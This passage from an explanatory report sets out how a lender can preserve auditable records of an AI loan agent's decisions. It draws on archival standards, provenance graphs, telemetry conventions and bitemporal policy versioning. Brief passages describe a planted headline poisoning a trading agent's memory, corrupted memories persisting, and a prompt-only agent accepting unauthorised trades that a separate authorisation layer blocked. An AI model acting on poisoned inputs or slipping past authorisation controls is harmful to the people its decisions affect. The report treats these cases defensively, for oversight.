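A reader who knows what 0.42 means still doesn't know whose ratio it was or what has happened to the record since. OAIS covers this with *preservation description information*, which comes in five kinds.

| Kind | What it covers | For the loan record |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Identifiers that single out the object | A decision number |
| Context | Why the object exists and how it relates to others | The application it answers; the later complaint |
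| Provenance | Where the object came from, who has held it, and what they did to it | The system that wrote the line; any move to new storage |
| Fixity | How to detect undocumented changes | A hash, the method that produced it, and a log of checks |
| Access rights | Who may see, use and preserve the object, and on what terms | Staff roles, auditors' access, data-protection limits |

In the OAIS sense, "context" means the business around the record. This differs from the context that a model receives, the prompt and the tool results, which is part of what the lender has to preserve.

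In editions before 2025, these five descriptions covered the data and their explanations together. Giaretta, Garrett and colleagues (2019) explained in *OAIS Version 3 Draft Updates* that whenever an archive improved an explanation, all five descriptions would in principle have to change too. In the 2025 edition they cover only the data, so the lender can add a note about the income field without changing the hash of the March line.

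Giaretta and colleagues made clear that explanations still need their own identifiers, hashes and histories. This matters more for a lender than for most archives, because whoever controls the definition of "debt ratio" controls what the old records mean. If the lender reworded the definition after a complaint arrived, the March line would pass every integrity check even though its meaning had changed.

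### Keeping the explanations current

An explanation that was sufficient last year may not be this year, because the readers have changed. The 2025 edition of the standard gives archives a separate function for noticing such changes, called *preservation watch*. It brings together reports about the readers, the technology and the archive's own circumstances, and archives widely used it before the standard named it. A lender only needs someone to ask, whenever a policy, a tool schema or the staff's vocabulary changes, which old records a newcomer would now misread. In July 2025, those would have been all the records containing a debt ratio. A dated note saying that earlier decisions used income after tax would have taken a few minutes to write and would have kept the reviewer from concluding that the stored ratio was wrong.

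According to Giaretta and colleagues, an archive can convert ageing data, leave them unchanged and add explanations, or hand them to another archive. For decision records, adding explanations is usually the safest option. If a lender tidied its database by converting old ratios to a gross-income basis, it would replace the numbers the agent used with different ones.

It is also better to write explanations early. CCSDS recommended in its draft that archives gather whatever explanations they can when the data arrive, because rediscovering them later is likely to cost more. CCSDS's *Information Preparation to Enable Long-Term Use* (2024), a guide for projects whose data may end up in an archive, lists things that "everyone knows" and nobody writes down. One example is the comment "will run on Cray-like machines", which may mean that the software needs computers that use double-precision numbers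 by default. The guide also mentions special values that stand for missing data. A loan agent's records could contain one, since a debt figure of 0 might mean that the applicant owes nothing or that the credit bureau never answered. If the bureau never answered, approving the loan on the basis of that 0 would be a serious error.

To make this testable, the 2025 edition introduced *preservation objectives*, which are things readers should be able to do with the preserved information. CCSDS wanted each objective to be specific, achievable and measurable. One for the lender might be that a credit auditor who has never worked there can use the record and the items it points to, within an hour, to recalculate the ratio and say whether C-12 required a decline. The test needs a correct answer for comparison, which the draft suggests creating early. The lender should have a person work through a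 few sample decisions soon after the agent makes them, while the rules are fresh, and store the results. If an auditor's answer in 2026 differed from the stored one, the lender would know that an explanation was missing or out of date.

### What explanations cannot repair

OAIS doesn't use the word "record". ISO suggests the nearest equivalent is the preserved data and their explanations inside an archival package, which leaves open whether the organisation captured enough. ISO 15489, the records-management standard, addresses that with four qualities. An *authentic* record is what it is said to be and comes from the stated source at the stated time. A *reliable* record gives a full and accurate account of the event, made at the time or soon afterwards by someone with direct knowledge or by a system that routinely does the work. A record with *integrity* is complete and unaltered. A *usable*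 record is one that people can find, retrieve, present and interpret.

The loan line is arguably authentic if the lender can prove which system wrote it and when. It is not reliable enough because it omits the income and debt figures. Integrity in ISO 15489 includes completeness, so it is stricter than the narrow integrity the line had from the start. The line is only half usable because it is easy to find but hard to interpret.

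OAIS helps mainly with interpretation. If the software discarded the income tool's answer after the run, a reader could learn from a perfect definition of "debt ratio" what kind of number is missing, but not that it was 3,000. A lender short of money should therefore capture the inputs first, because staff can still write the explanation later if they remember the rules or can find old documents, but a discarded figure may be impossible to recover.

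Archives commonly use PREMIS, a data dictionary maintained by the Library of Congress, to store descriptions in a database. Its data model has four kinds of entity: objects, events, agents and rights. Versions 3 and 4 of C-12 would each be an object. The replacement on 1 June 2025 would be an event linked to both, with a date, an outcome and a link to the manager who approved it. The reviewer could then start from C-12 and find out which text applied in March. PREMIS uses "agent" broadly, for any person, organisation or piece of software involved in an event, so the loan agent, the manager and the backup program would all be agents.

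PREMIS was developed to record what happens to files after a repository receives them, such as copying, format conversion and hash checks, so it suits policies, prompts and schemas that a lender must preserve for years. W3C PROV, a general standard for provenance, is a more natural starting point for recording the sequence of steps inside a single run.

### Paradata, or documenting the process

Archivists have recently borrowed another term, *paradata*, for records of how something came about. InterPARES Trust AI, an international research partnership on AI and archives, uses it for information about the procedures and tools that created or processed an information resource, and about the people who carried out those procedures. Davet, Hamidzadeh and colleagues proposed this definition in *Tracking the Functions of AI as Paradata & Pursuing Archival Accountability*, in response to the growing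 number of experiments with AI in archives. Ordinary metadata might identify a file as a credit decision of 10 March 2025. Paradata would also record that the agent called the income tool and read version 3 of C-12, and whether anybody reviewed the result.

Liu and Huvila's *Methods for Generating and Documenting Paradata* distinguishes paradata written before a process begins from paradata captured while it happens. The lender's prompt, policy and workflow diagram are the first kind, and the trace of a run is the second. Because an agent chooses its own steps, the documents written in advance show what the lender expected, and only the trace can show whether the agent opened the policy file. Reviewers need both to see where the agent departed from the plan.

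The definition's reference to people is easy to overlook in an automated system. Huvila (2025), writing about AI in humanities research, argues that documentation must cover how people used a system as well as its technical characteristics. In the loan case, a perfect trace would still leave out whether staff treated the agent's output as final or as a suggestion they could overrule. If they overruled a tenth of declines but never looked at this one, the applicant has a stronger grievance than a reader could tell from the trace alone.

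Paradata might also help with a gap in the law. *Navigating accountability* (Cameron, Franks and colleagues, 2025) examines what a sample of AI laws, regulations and frameworks from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Singapore implies about records. It finds that the texts clearly describe activities that imply a need to create and preserve records, but that it can be difficult to identify which documents would be sufficient evidence. Article 12 of the AI Act, for example, defines logs by their purpose.

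Cameron and colleagues suggest that research on paradata could help organisations identify the relevant material. This is a reasonable proposal, but their study is a conceptual analysis of published texts and did not test whether organisations that collect paradata satisfy a regulator. The definition is also very broad. Almost everything in a trace is information about procedures and tools and so counts as paradata, which means a lender still has to decide which items a reader would need in order to check a decision.

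### How far archival practice fits a lender

Much of the paradata research concerns the use of AI in archival work, which differs from keeping records of an AI agent's decisions. *Trusted Data Forever* (Frontoni, Paolanti and colleagues, 2022) lists four aims for InterPARES Trust AI. Two are to develop AI for records and archives and to weigh the benefits and risks of using it there, and another is for archival principles to inform responsible AI more generally. An archive that uses AI to catalogue old letters still has the letters if the catalogue is wrong, but a decision made by a lender's AI agent may exist only in the agent's own records.

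The archival work closest to the lender's problem is *Preserving paradata for accountability of semi-autonomous AI agents in dynamic environments*, by Cameron, Hamidzadeh and colleagues. They treat real-time AI systems as a form of computerised control in settings that people normally manage under time pressure, and argue that such systems need robust capacities for documentation and records. Their framework draws on control theory, which suits systems that react continuously to their surroundings. A loan agent that decides one case at a time is easier to document in that respect because each decision has a clear beginning and end.

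OAIS also assumes that the archive can define its readers. A space agency can reasonably expect people who request its measurements to know some physics. The lender can decide whom it writes for, but it can't control who will read the record, and the reader may be a judge or the applicant's new lawyer. Confidentiality is also less of a problem for scientific archives. Gray, Carozzi and Woan (2011), in *Managing Research Data in Big Science*, note that large physics projects rarely, if ever, produce commercially sensitive data. A loan file contains a lot of personal data and may become evidence against the organisation that keeps it.

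That last point creates a conflict of interest. In the usual OAIS arrangement, a producer hands data to an archive, which can send them back if they are poorly explained. Here the lender is both producer and archive, and a vague record may suit it. CCSDS allowed for one organisation having both roles, and acknowledged that preservation may then conflict with producing results quickly. It soundly advised designers to document how they resolved the conflict, but this doesn't give anyone the power to reject a bad record. Internal audit could take on the archive's role by refusing to let a new version of the agent go live until its field definitions pass a test with an outside reader.

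An archive may prepare a package for each dataset, but a lender whose agent decides thousands of cases a week can use the same explanations for many of them. If the agent's records have 30 fields and each changes meaning every two years on average, the lender has to write about 15 new definitions a year, regardless of how many loans it considers. Each decision then needs only a link to the right version.

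The lender doesn't have to hold every explanation itself. APTrust's *4.2.5.3 Have access to the requisite Representation Information* requires a repository to have access to the explanations, but allows it to rely on shared registries. This saves work for widely published file formats. Relying on an outside copy is riskier for a vendor's tool schema, which the vendor may take down when it retires the product. CCSDS recommended that an archive which relies on another have a formal agreement that includes notice of any change that might affect it. The lender should ask its vendors for the same, or save a copy of the schema.

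The larger demand is on staff attention. CCSDS notes in its 2024 guide that projects often don't realise they need a budget for this work and are unsure what to collect, so they collect very little. Research on AI documentation provides little assurance so far that the effort is worthwhile. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) analysed 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies of their use, and described both the governance benefits and the practical difficulties as underexplored.

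Record-keeping can also change what it documents. *Accountability Capture* (2025), which includes a survey of 100 professionals, examines how organisations reconfigure their systems to meet record-keeping demands. It also covers the unintended side effects of these changes and the new risks of surveillance and loss of privacy. A lender might make staff choose a reason from a menu each time they overrule the agent. The records would be easy to explain, but some staff would pick the first item every time, and others would stop overruling the agent to avoid the menu.

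The lender can start by defining only the fields that could reverse a decision. For C-12, these are the income, the debts, the ratio and the ceiling, and the other 26 can wait. The lender can then give one old record to someone outside the credit team and see where they get stuck.

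## Recording what the agent knew and did

Much of what an agent works with is as easy to lose as the income tool's answer. For every model call, the surrounding software assembles a text and sends it to the model. Unless a developer has set up the software to save that text, the lender may have no copy of it a minute later.

*AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (Alnasir, 2026) requires that wherever a model's output determines what happens next, the record identify at least the model version, the state of the inputs, the decision rule or threshold, and the branch that followed. The loan line adequately records only the branch.

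### What disappears after a run

A reviewer who has to explain a decision to an applicant needs more than that minimum.

| Item | What to keep | Why the lender can't recover it later |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The full text of every model call, in order | Software builds it from changing parts and may cut or summarise older ones |
| Case facts | Each value, its source, the period it describes and when it arrived | Staff correct and update application files |
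| Retrieved passages | The search query, the passages returned and their document versions | The same search returns other passages once the collection changes |
| Memory | The entries the agent read, and when and from what it wrote them | The agent overwrites them |
| Tool calls | Arguments, results or errors, times and schema versions | The data behind the tool change |
| Tools on offer | The list the agent could choose from | A later list may differ |
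| Model, prompt and policy | Exact versions and the model's settings | The lender or its vendor replaces them |
| Output | The model's reply, including its stated reasons | A rerun may give another reply |
| Action | What the software did, with confirmation from the system it affected | Later updates overwrite the status |
| People | Approvals, overrides and reviews: who, when, and what they saw | Staff forget or leave |
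| Cases without an action | Refusals, waits and lapses | Nothing happened that would have triggered a log entry |

Retrieved passages are the easiest item to miss, because a team that archives the whole policy can believe it has kept them. Suppose C-12 had a second paragraph that allowed a higher ratio for applicants with large savings, but the agent's search returned only the first paragraph, with the 40% ceiling. A reviewer who found the whole policy in the archive would assume that the agent had seen the exception and decided it didn't apply. Only a stored copy of the retrieved passage would show that the agent never saw the exception.

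The record should include each tool call's arguments as well as its result. If it shows only a result of 3,000, a reviewer can't tell whether the agent asked about the wrong person or the wrong month. The record should also include failed attempts, since an agent that received an error and then a figure had different information from one that received the figure on the first try.

The agent's output can also differ from the action taken. The agent may write "decline" but the program that sends the letter may fail, so the applicant keeps waiting for an answer that the lender believes it has sent. Ren and colleagues describe ReguSim, a test of trading agents that distinguishes an agent's statements, the order it attempts, whether a control blocks the order and what a monitor can see. A lender can likewise store the agent's reply, the instruction the software issued and the letter service's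 receipt separately.

When an employee overrides an agent, what the agent would have done is the detail most easily lost. If the employee changes an approval to a decline and the case system shows only the final status, a reviewer will blame the agent for the employee's decision, and any count of the agent's errors will be wrong. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, records what the agent would have done, along with the employee's role or pseudonym and their reason for the override.

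### Decisions that lead to no action

Logging software usually records actions, so a case in which no action follows leaves no trace. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes recording the decision instead, so that refusals, expired permissions and unused permissions also leave a record. Like Sharif's format, this is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and neither of these has official standing. B claims that systems rarely keep records of refusals, although people need those records most often. This claim is based on practical experience, not a survey.

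The idea still fits lending well. Suppose the agent asks an applicant for a missing payslip on 10 March, the applicant doesn't send it, and the application lapses after 30 days. The applicant may see this as a rejection, but a log of actions would contain only the request for the payslip.

B's rule is to write a record when entering any state that somebody may later need to reason about. Here the record would read "waiting for payslip since 10 March, lapses 9 April under the 30-day rule". Until another record replaces it, a reader can take the case to be waiting. The entry should name the rule as well as the date, because a reviewer can check the date against a rule that already existed, whereas a date alone could be an excuse written afterwards. The record can't show that anyone is working on the case because, as B acknowledges, a party that truthfully records a state and then does nothing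 looks the same as one making progress.

Records can also fail to show whether an approval came before the action it was meant to authorize. Suppose a manager must approve every large loan before the lender pays it out. The approval and payment records can agree on the applicant, amount and account even if the manager clicked "approve" an hour after the money left. Timestamps settle the order only if the reader trusts both clocks. B suggests that the software create a single-use code at the moment of approval and block the payment without it. A payment record that contains the code must then be later than the approval.

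Ren and colleagues review a design for trading agents, *Authority-Inference Separation*, that works in much this way. The agent can only propose a trade, and separate software checks the proposal and issues a one-time token for that exact trade. The design accepted none of 36 unauthorised attempts and all 8 valid ones, while an agent with the rules only in its prompt accepted 20 of the 36. The test is small and shows only that the mechanism works as intended. The design is useful for record-keeping because the check produces evidence of the approval as a by-product.

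### What studies of trading agents record

The survey by Ren and colleagues comes closest to counting how often such items are recorded. It lists ten signals that a reviewer would want and illustrates them with an invented trade. On Day 1 an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent stores the belief that the outlook for the chipmaker Nvidia is positive. It orders 2,000 shares on Day 3 and 1,000 on Day 5. A loss on Day 9 prompts a review. The table lists the signals in order of how often studies record them, starting with the most frequent.

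| Signal | What it would show about the trade |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and confidence | "Upgrade signals upside", at 90% confidence |
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline, its feed and its arrival time |
| Model version and configuration | The model and prompt versions behind both orders |
| Messages between agents | An analyst agent passing the belief to a trader agent |
| Evaluation over time | Earlier calls made at 90% confidence were right 60% of the time |
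| State and memory | The belief, written on Day 1 and read on Days 3 and 5 |
| Order linked to intent | The Day 5 order, tied to the belief and to a check of the agent's mandate |
| Human intervention | The approval that released the Day 5 order |
| External records | A broker's statement of 2,800 shares, where the agent believes it holds 3,000 |
| Identical-input replay | The Day 5 decision, run again with and without the headline |

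When Ren and colleagues count studies, they use a slightly different version of the reconstruction test that the loan line failed. Their version has five parts: dated inputs, the agent's reasoning, a link between each order and its purpose, the model's version and settings, and any human involvement.

None of the reviewed studies records all five items, and the closest ones record three each. *Alpha Arena* and *NextFund* record inputs, reasoning and links to orders. *FinAbstain*, which lets an agent decline to forecast, records inputs, reasoning and referrals to a person. *Authority-Inference Separation* records links to orders, approvals and the policy version.

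These codes are provisional, because one person assigned them, often from summaries of the studies. The coding rules are generous about time-stamped inputs, which count if a study fixes what was available on each date, even if it doesn't save what each decision used. They are stricter about the model, where giving its name isn't enough. More importantly, the count is weak evidence of what trading firms keep, because these are research papers, and someone testing whether an agent can beat the market has little reason to log a manager's approval. The count does suggest that a lender looking for a published, tested design that covers all five parts won't find one among these studies.

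The ordering is more informative than the count. Reasoning text ranks first because agents produce it anyway, while the lowest-ranked signals require someone to connect the agent's software to another system or to a person.

### Linking the pieces

Even when a folder holds the right files, the reader still has to work out which income figure went into which decision. W3C PROV, a provenance standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a vocabulary for such connections. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) describes PROV's three core classes. An *entity* is a piece of data, an *activity* is a process, and an *agent* is a person or piece of software responsible for an activity. Both the credit department and the loan agent are therefore agents in PROV.

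The standard connects these with named links, including:

- *used*, from an activity to an entity it took in;
- *wasGeneratedBy*, from an entity to the activity that produced it;
- *wasDerivedFrom*, from one entity to an earlier one;
- *wasInformedBy*, from an activity to another whose output it relied on;
- *wasAssociatedWith*, from an activity to the agent responsible;
- *wasAttributedTo*, from an entity to the agent responsible.

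All of these point from a result towards its origins. Drawn this way, the loan decision looks like this:

```
decline, ratio 0.42
 └─ wasGeneratedBy ─> final model call
     ├─ wasAssociatedWith ─> loan agent
     ├─ used ─> prompt
     ├─ used ─> debts: 1,260
     │           └─ wasDerivedFrom ─> application form
     ├─ used ─> policy C-12, version 3
     │           └─ wasAttributedTo ─> credit department
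     └─ used ─> income: 3,000
                 └─ wasGeneratedBy ─> income tool call
                     ├─ used ─> income schema (net)
                     └─ wasInformedBy ─> first model call
```

PROV does not specifically define prompts or models. Souza and colleagues added them in PROV-AGENT, where an AI agent is a type of PROV agent, tool executions and model calls are types of activity, and prompts and responses are types of entity. Each model call links to its prompt, its response, and a description of the model with its name, provider and settings. Because these additions use PROV's ordinary links, one query can trace a final result back through the model's response and prompt to the raw data.

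The researchers built this into Flowcept, an open-source recorder. A programmer adds a marker line above each tool's code and wraps the object that calls the model. Flowcept saves the inputs, outputs, prompts and responses as the agent runs. Their test case was metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US. An agent bases its settings for each layer partly on its choices for earlier layers, so one bad choice can spoil the rest of the part.

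The evaluation was preliminary. The live connection between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the researchers showed which questions the graph could answer but did not measure whether it helped people find errors. Their first version stored only an ID and a name for each agent. The design has room for version details, but a lender that copied the first version would have to add them.

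### Following the links backwards and forwards

To find the causes of the decline, the reviewer starts at the top of the graph and follows the links down. The final model call used an income of 3,000, which came from a tool call that ran under a schema defining income as net. The reviewer would have caught both of the December 2026 mistakes this way, because the same path leads to version 3 of the policy.

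The lender can also follow the links in the opposite direction to find everything that depended on a faulty input. Suppose the lender confirms that the drafters of version 4 intended its ceiling to apply to net income. Starting from the July 2025 schema, the lender finds every income figure that the tool produced under it, then every model call that used one of those figures, then every decision that relied on those calls. The list would include any borrower who, like the applicant with debts of 1,700, passed only because the agent used gross income.

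That borrower got the loan and has no reason to complain, so a lender that waits for complaints would probably miss the case. Ren and colleagues make the same point about trading. In one set of attacks on trading agents, the median loss from a successful attack was zero, so reviewing decisions only after a loss would miss many of the compromised ones.

An agent's memory adds steps between a source document and a decision. Suppose the agent reads a payslip on 4 March 2025 and saves a note that the applicant's employer pays every four weeks, when it actually pays monthly. From then on, the agent multiplies the pay of that employer's staff by 13/12 to get a monthly figure. Another employee takes home 2,400 a month and has debts of 1,020, a ratio of 42.5%. The agent uses 2,600 instead, gets 39.2% and approves the loan. Every input in the second applicant's own file is correct. To find the case,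 the lender needs links from the payslip to the note and from the note to each model call that read it.

None of the agent designs that Ren and colleagues reviewed records which later decisions relied on a given stored belief, although the survey describes experiments in which corrupted memories persisted across sessions.

A forward search will usually return too many cases, because a *used* link shows only that the note was in the context. It is harder to tell whether the note affected the answer. Ren and colleagues propose marking every link as observed, declared or inferred, which helps separate the two. The software can observe that it put the note into the prompt, whereas "I relied on the note" is the agent's own declaration. For C-12, the lender can narrow the list by redoing the arithmetic with the correct pay. It can't do this for decisions that depend on the agent's judgement of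 a free-text letter.

The search can also return too few cases. If a programmer forgets the marker line above one tool, the graph won't connect anything downstream of that tool to what went into it. Ren and colleagues suggest testing for this by planting a known fault, then counting how many affected decisions a reviewer finds and how many unaffected ones they flag. None of the studies in the survey had done this. Without good links, the results may well be modest. On *Who&When*, a benchmark of failed runs by teams of agents, the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

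### Copying content or pointing to it

Full contexts take up little space, though people often object that they take up too much. If a context has 20,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and each takes 4 bytes, one context is 80 KB and a million are 80 GB, which fits on a phone. At 5,000 decisions a week, the lender would take almost four years to make a million decisions.

Much of each context, such as the prompt, the tool schemas and the policy, is the same every time, so the lender can store that text once and have each decision record refer to it. If the shared text is 15,000 tokens, the remaining 5,000 take 20 KB per decision, or about 20 GB for the million decisions. Even if the shared text changed every day for those four years, all its versions together would take less than 90 MB.

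The estimate assumes one model call per decision. If the agent makes five calls of that length and the software saves the whole context each time, storage grows from 80 GB to 400 GB. A better method is to save each message once and keep a list of the messages in each call. Reviewers need the list to tell which messages the model still had, because software may drop older ones when a context grows too long.

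A lender should generally copy information that belongs to one case into that case's record, and use pointers for items that many cases share. Pointers save space, but losing a shared item affects many decisions. If the lender loses the only copy of version 3 of C-12, it can't check any decision made under that version, whereas losing one applicant's copied income figure leaves only one decision unexplained. The 60 GB saving is therefore worthwhile only if the lender keeps several copies of the shared items and each pointer includes an exact version and a hash. The reviewer was misled because the pointer contained only "C-12".

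Sharif's draft goes much further. To protect privacy, it forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit records, which contain only their hashes. A reviewer who obtained the income figure elsewhere could confirm that the agent used it, but if nobody had kept the figure, the record would not show what it was. The privacy gain is also smaller than Sharif suggests. His claim that nobody can recover content from its hash holds for long, varied text, but if the software hashed only a monthly income, anyone with a computer could hash every plausible income until one matched.

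Sharif allows raw data to be kept in a separate system with its own access controls, linked by record number, and describes this as an option for debugging. For a lender, that system would hold the evidence, so it would need the same retention period as the hashes. A team that thinks of it as a debugging tool is likely to delete the data after a few weeks.

### What standard telemetry captures

Many lenders will build their recorder on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the operational data that software emits. Its conventions for generative AI specify the fields for a *span*, the record of one operation, such as a model call.

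OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the name of the model that answered, its settings and the number of input and output tokens. Recording the messages, standing instructions and tool definitions is opt-in, and software may truncate the messages even when a developer has turned this on. By default, the lender would learn that the model received 20,000 tokens, but would not have the text itself.

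| What the reviewer needs | In the OpenTelemetry conventions |
|---|---|
| Model requested and model that answered | Expected where available |
| Version of the agent | Expected where available |
| Prompt, messages and replies | Opt-in; software may truncate them |
| Tool schemas | Opt-in, because they can be large |
| Tool arguments and results | Fields exist |
| Retrieved passages | An identifier and a relevance score; text not required |
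| Policy version | No field |
| Approvals and overrides | No field |

The row on retrieved passages comes from the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*. A log that follows this list exactly could record only that the agent retrieved "doc_123" with a relevance of 0.95. A reviewer could then see what the agent had read only if doc_123 still existed and had not changed.

These fields are missing because the conventions are meant for developers. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader* points out that a developer can use them to trace a failure to a particular build of an agent, while an auditor also asks who authorised the agent, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. Ren and colleagues note that the conventions have no field for the date an input refers to or the intent behind an order. They still recommend building on the conventions, since a firm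 can attach its own fields to each span. A lender could add the policy version, the reviewer's role and the period an income figure covers.

Sampling defaults elsewhere in the telemetry system can discard these records. Operators often keep only a sample of spans to save money, and the conventions list the fields that are useful for choosing it. A sample is enough for spotting slow responses, but a lender that keeps only 10% of spans has no record for 90% of applicants, so spans for credit decisions have to be exempt from sampling.

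The names of log fields also change. OpenTelemetry has renamed "prompt tokens" to "input tokens" and removed the old field for prompt text. Under its guidance, existing software keeps emitting the older names by default until a user opts in to the new ones, so two programs in the same company can describe the same event differently. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that they were still in development, with no official release, as of 21 August. Every stored span therefore needs to include the version of the conventions it follows, or a reader in 2030 may not know how to interpret its fields.

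### A full record of the March decision

The record below shows what the lender could have stored instead of its single line. The times, the model snapshot and other details missing from that line are invented. The record includes an explicit entry where nothing happened, because a blank could also mean that the software failed to write one. "Copied" marks content stored with the case, and "pointer" marks a shared item that the lender keeps elsewhere under a hash. The hashes are shortened here. Ren and colleagues grade each field of their sample record by the strength of its evidence, and only the agent's rationale relies on the agent's own account. That is also true of the record below, provided software outside the agent writes the other entries.

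```
DECISION      D-0417, application A-88213
Outcome       decline, 10 March 2025, 14:03:10
Format        record format 2, field definitions 5
Keep until    10 September 2030, or longer if on hold

FACTS USED
Income        3,000 a month after tax, for February 2025
              source: income tool, 14:02:07 (copied)
Debts         1,260 a month
              source: application form, 7 March 2025 (copied)
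Ratio         1,260 / 3,000 = 0.42
Rule          decline above 0.40

STEPS
14:02:05      model call 1: asks for income of A-88213,
              February 2025
14:02:07      income tool: net_income = 3000
              errors: none; retries: none
14:02:40      policy search: "existing debt limit"
              result: C-12, version 3, paragraph 1 (copied)
14:03:10      model call 2: "decline"
Context       both calls, message by message (case text
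              copied, shared text by pointer)
Memory        none read

VERSIONS IN FORCE
Policy        C-12, version 3 (pointer, hash 7be1...)
Prompt        loan prompt, version 17 (pointer, hash 9c42...)
Model         requested: lender-default
              answered: example-model-2025-01-20
Settings      temperature 0
Income tool   schema 6: "net_income: monthly income
              after tax" (pointer, hash 03fa...)
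Tools offered income, policy search, document request

AGENT'S OWN ACCOUNT (a claim, not evidence of the cause)
"The debt ratio of 42% is above the 40% ceiling."

PEOPLE
Approval      not required
Review        none before the notice went out
Override      none

ACTION
Notice        decline letter, 10 March 2025, 15:30
Confirmation  letter service, receipt 55190

LINKS
decline       wasGeneratedBy     model call 2
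model call 2  wasAssociatedWith  loan agent
model call 2  used               income, debts, prompt,
                                 C-12 version 3
income        wasGeneratedBy     income tool call
income call   used               schema 6
income call   wasInformedBy      model call 1
debts         wasDerivedFrom     application form

ADDED LATER (entries above unchanged)
1 Dec 2026    complaint received; deletion suspended for
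              this record and every item it points to
```

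## Versioning policies so that old decisions can be checked

The full record of the March decision points to version 3 of C-12, so a reviewer can compare the recorded ratio with the ceiling in that version. This is an *as-of check*, which tests recorded facts against the rules in force on a stated date.

The comparison is easy once the reviewer knows which rule applied on that date, but a version number often doesn't settle that.

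### What a version number leaves out

Suppose someone applies for a loan on 28 May 2025 with a debt ratio of 44%, and the agent decides on 3 June, two days after version 4 of the policy took effect. Version 3 requires the agent to decline the application, but version 4 doesn't. The archive holds both texts, but which one applies depends on whether the lender goes by the date of the application or the date of the decision. That rule may be recorded only in the memo that announced version 4.

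Statutes raise the same problem, since a law can be in force without applying to a given case. *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (2025) gives the example of a tax law that is in force in October but applies only to taxable events from January. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) separates three questions about a rule: what its text was on a date, whether that text was in force, and whether it applied to events on that date. On 3 June, version 4 existed and was in force, but it might not have covered an application from May.

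Transitional rules can change many outcomes. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote Korea's definition of a small or medium enterprise as a program and compared its results with what listed companies had disclosed about their own status across 10,901 company-years. Korea introduced new size limits in 2015, but an addendum let companies that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until 31 March 2018. Adding this provision raised the program's agreement with the disclosures from 83–86% to 89–90%. The addendum is easy to miss because it isn't in the main text, and easy to apply after it expired because the official consolidated text still prints it years later.

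A lender's policies are much shorter than a national statute, but its memos, waivers and product exceptions do the same job, and staff probably file them with less care. For each policy, a reviewer has to be able to retrieve:

- the exact text of every version;
- the period in which it applied, and which date in a case counts;
- the exceptions, including transitional rules and waivers, each with its own dates;
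- the clause that decided the case.

The clause belongs in the decision record, because it differs from case to case. D-0417 names paragraph 1.

*Brain API* (2026), a paper on a control layer for agents, compares two kinds of record on six questions that an auditor might ask. An ordinary log entry, with one proposal, a verdict and any violation messages, contained enough information to answer two of them. A fuller record, which also covered the alternatives and why the system rejected them, contained enough to answer all six, and the researchers re-derived 10 out of 10 decisions from it. Because their check took the recorded result of each policy test as given, it showed that the decisions followed from the records but did not establish whether the system had applied the right policy.

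### Two dates for every rule

Database researchers have standard names for the dates involved. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the *valid time* of a fact as the time when it is true in the reality that the database models, and its *transaction time* as the time when it is current in the database. A policy rule's valid time is the period in which it applied to cases. Its transaction time starts when somebody enters it in the lender's system and ends when somebody replaces that entry. A *bitemporal* database records both times.

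Fowler (2005) explains the difference with a payroll example in *Temporal Patterns*. A company believes that an employee earns $100 a day and pays him at that rate on 25 February. On 15 March it learns that his rate had risen to $211 from 15 February. His correct rate for 25 February was therefore $211, but explaining the cheque he got requires the $100 rate that the company had on record at the time.

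A system that keeps only one date for each rule can't distinguish a rule that changed after a decision from a rule that people had wrong at the time. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) points out that the two cases have very different implications for an audit.

One more complication makes the loan case depend on this. Suppose the credit committee had raised the ceiling to 43% from 1 March 2025, but the published text of version 3 kept the old figure of 40%. Somebody notices and records the correction on 1 April. On 20 May the lender records version 4, which will apply from 1 June. Its policy register now looks like this:

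| Ceiling | Valid time: cases it applied to | Transaction time: when the register held this entry as current |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | From 1 October 2024, no end date | 1 October 2024 to 31 March 2025 |
| 40% | 1 October 2024 to 28 February 2025 | Since 1 April 2025 |
| 43% | From 1 March 2025, no end date | 1 April to 19 May 2025 |
| 43% | 1 March to 31 May 2025 | Since 20 May 2025 |
| 45% | From 1 June 2025, no end date | Since 20 May 2025 |

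Each change closes the affected entry and adds new ones, so the register still shows what the lender believed on any given day. As Jensen and colleagues define transaction times, the system supplies them and nobody can change past ones. This protects the applicant, because a "correction" that the lender came up with only after the complaint arrived would be dated December 2026 in the register. Fowler sees no situation, other than fraud, that requires changing this date retroactively.

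### Three answers about the same decline

To find the ceiling, the reviewer has to enter two dates. The first is the day for which they want the rule, and the second limits the search to what was known by that day.

| Purpose | Rule for | As known on | Ceiling | Decline at 42% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | 10 March 2025 | 10 March 2025 | 40% | Right |
| Redress | 10 March 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 43% | Wrong |
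| Current use | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 45% | Wrong |

It is fair to assign blame according to the rule that the agent and the staff could have known. The agent followed that rule. The fault was in how the lender published version 3, so changing the agent would fix nothing.

The applicant is owed a different answer because the committee had already raised the ceiling, and the application would not have failed on this ground under the rule that should have applied. The lender should reopen the case, although whether it also owes compensation is a legal question. The 45% ceiling matters only if the applicant wants to apply again, and the lender would first have to decide whether that ceiling refers to net or gross income.

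Reviewers can easily get the wrong answer by leaving out a date. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (2025) describes a lookup for legal texts that accepts both dates but uses the present for any the user omits. In the lender's register, a reviewer who entered only "10 March 2025" as the date of the rule would get 43% and might blame the agent for ignoring a ceiling that had not yet been published. A reviewer who entered neither date would get 45%.

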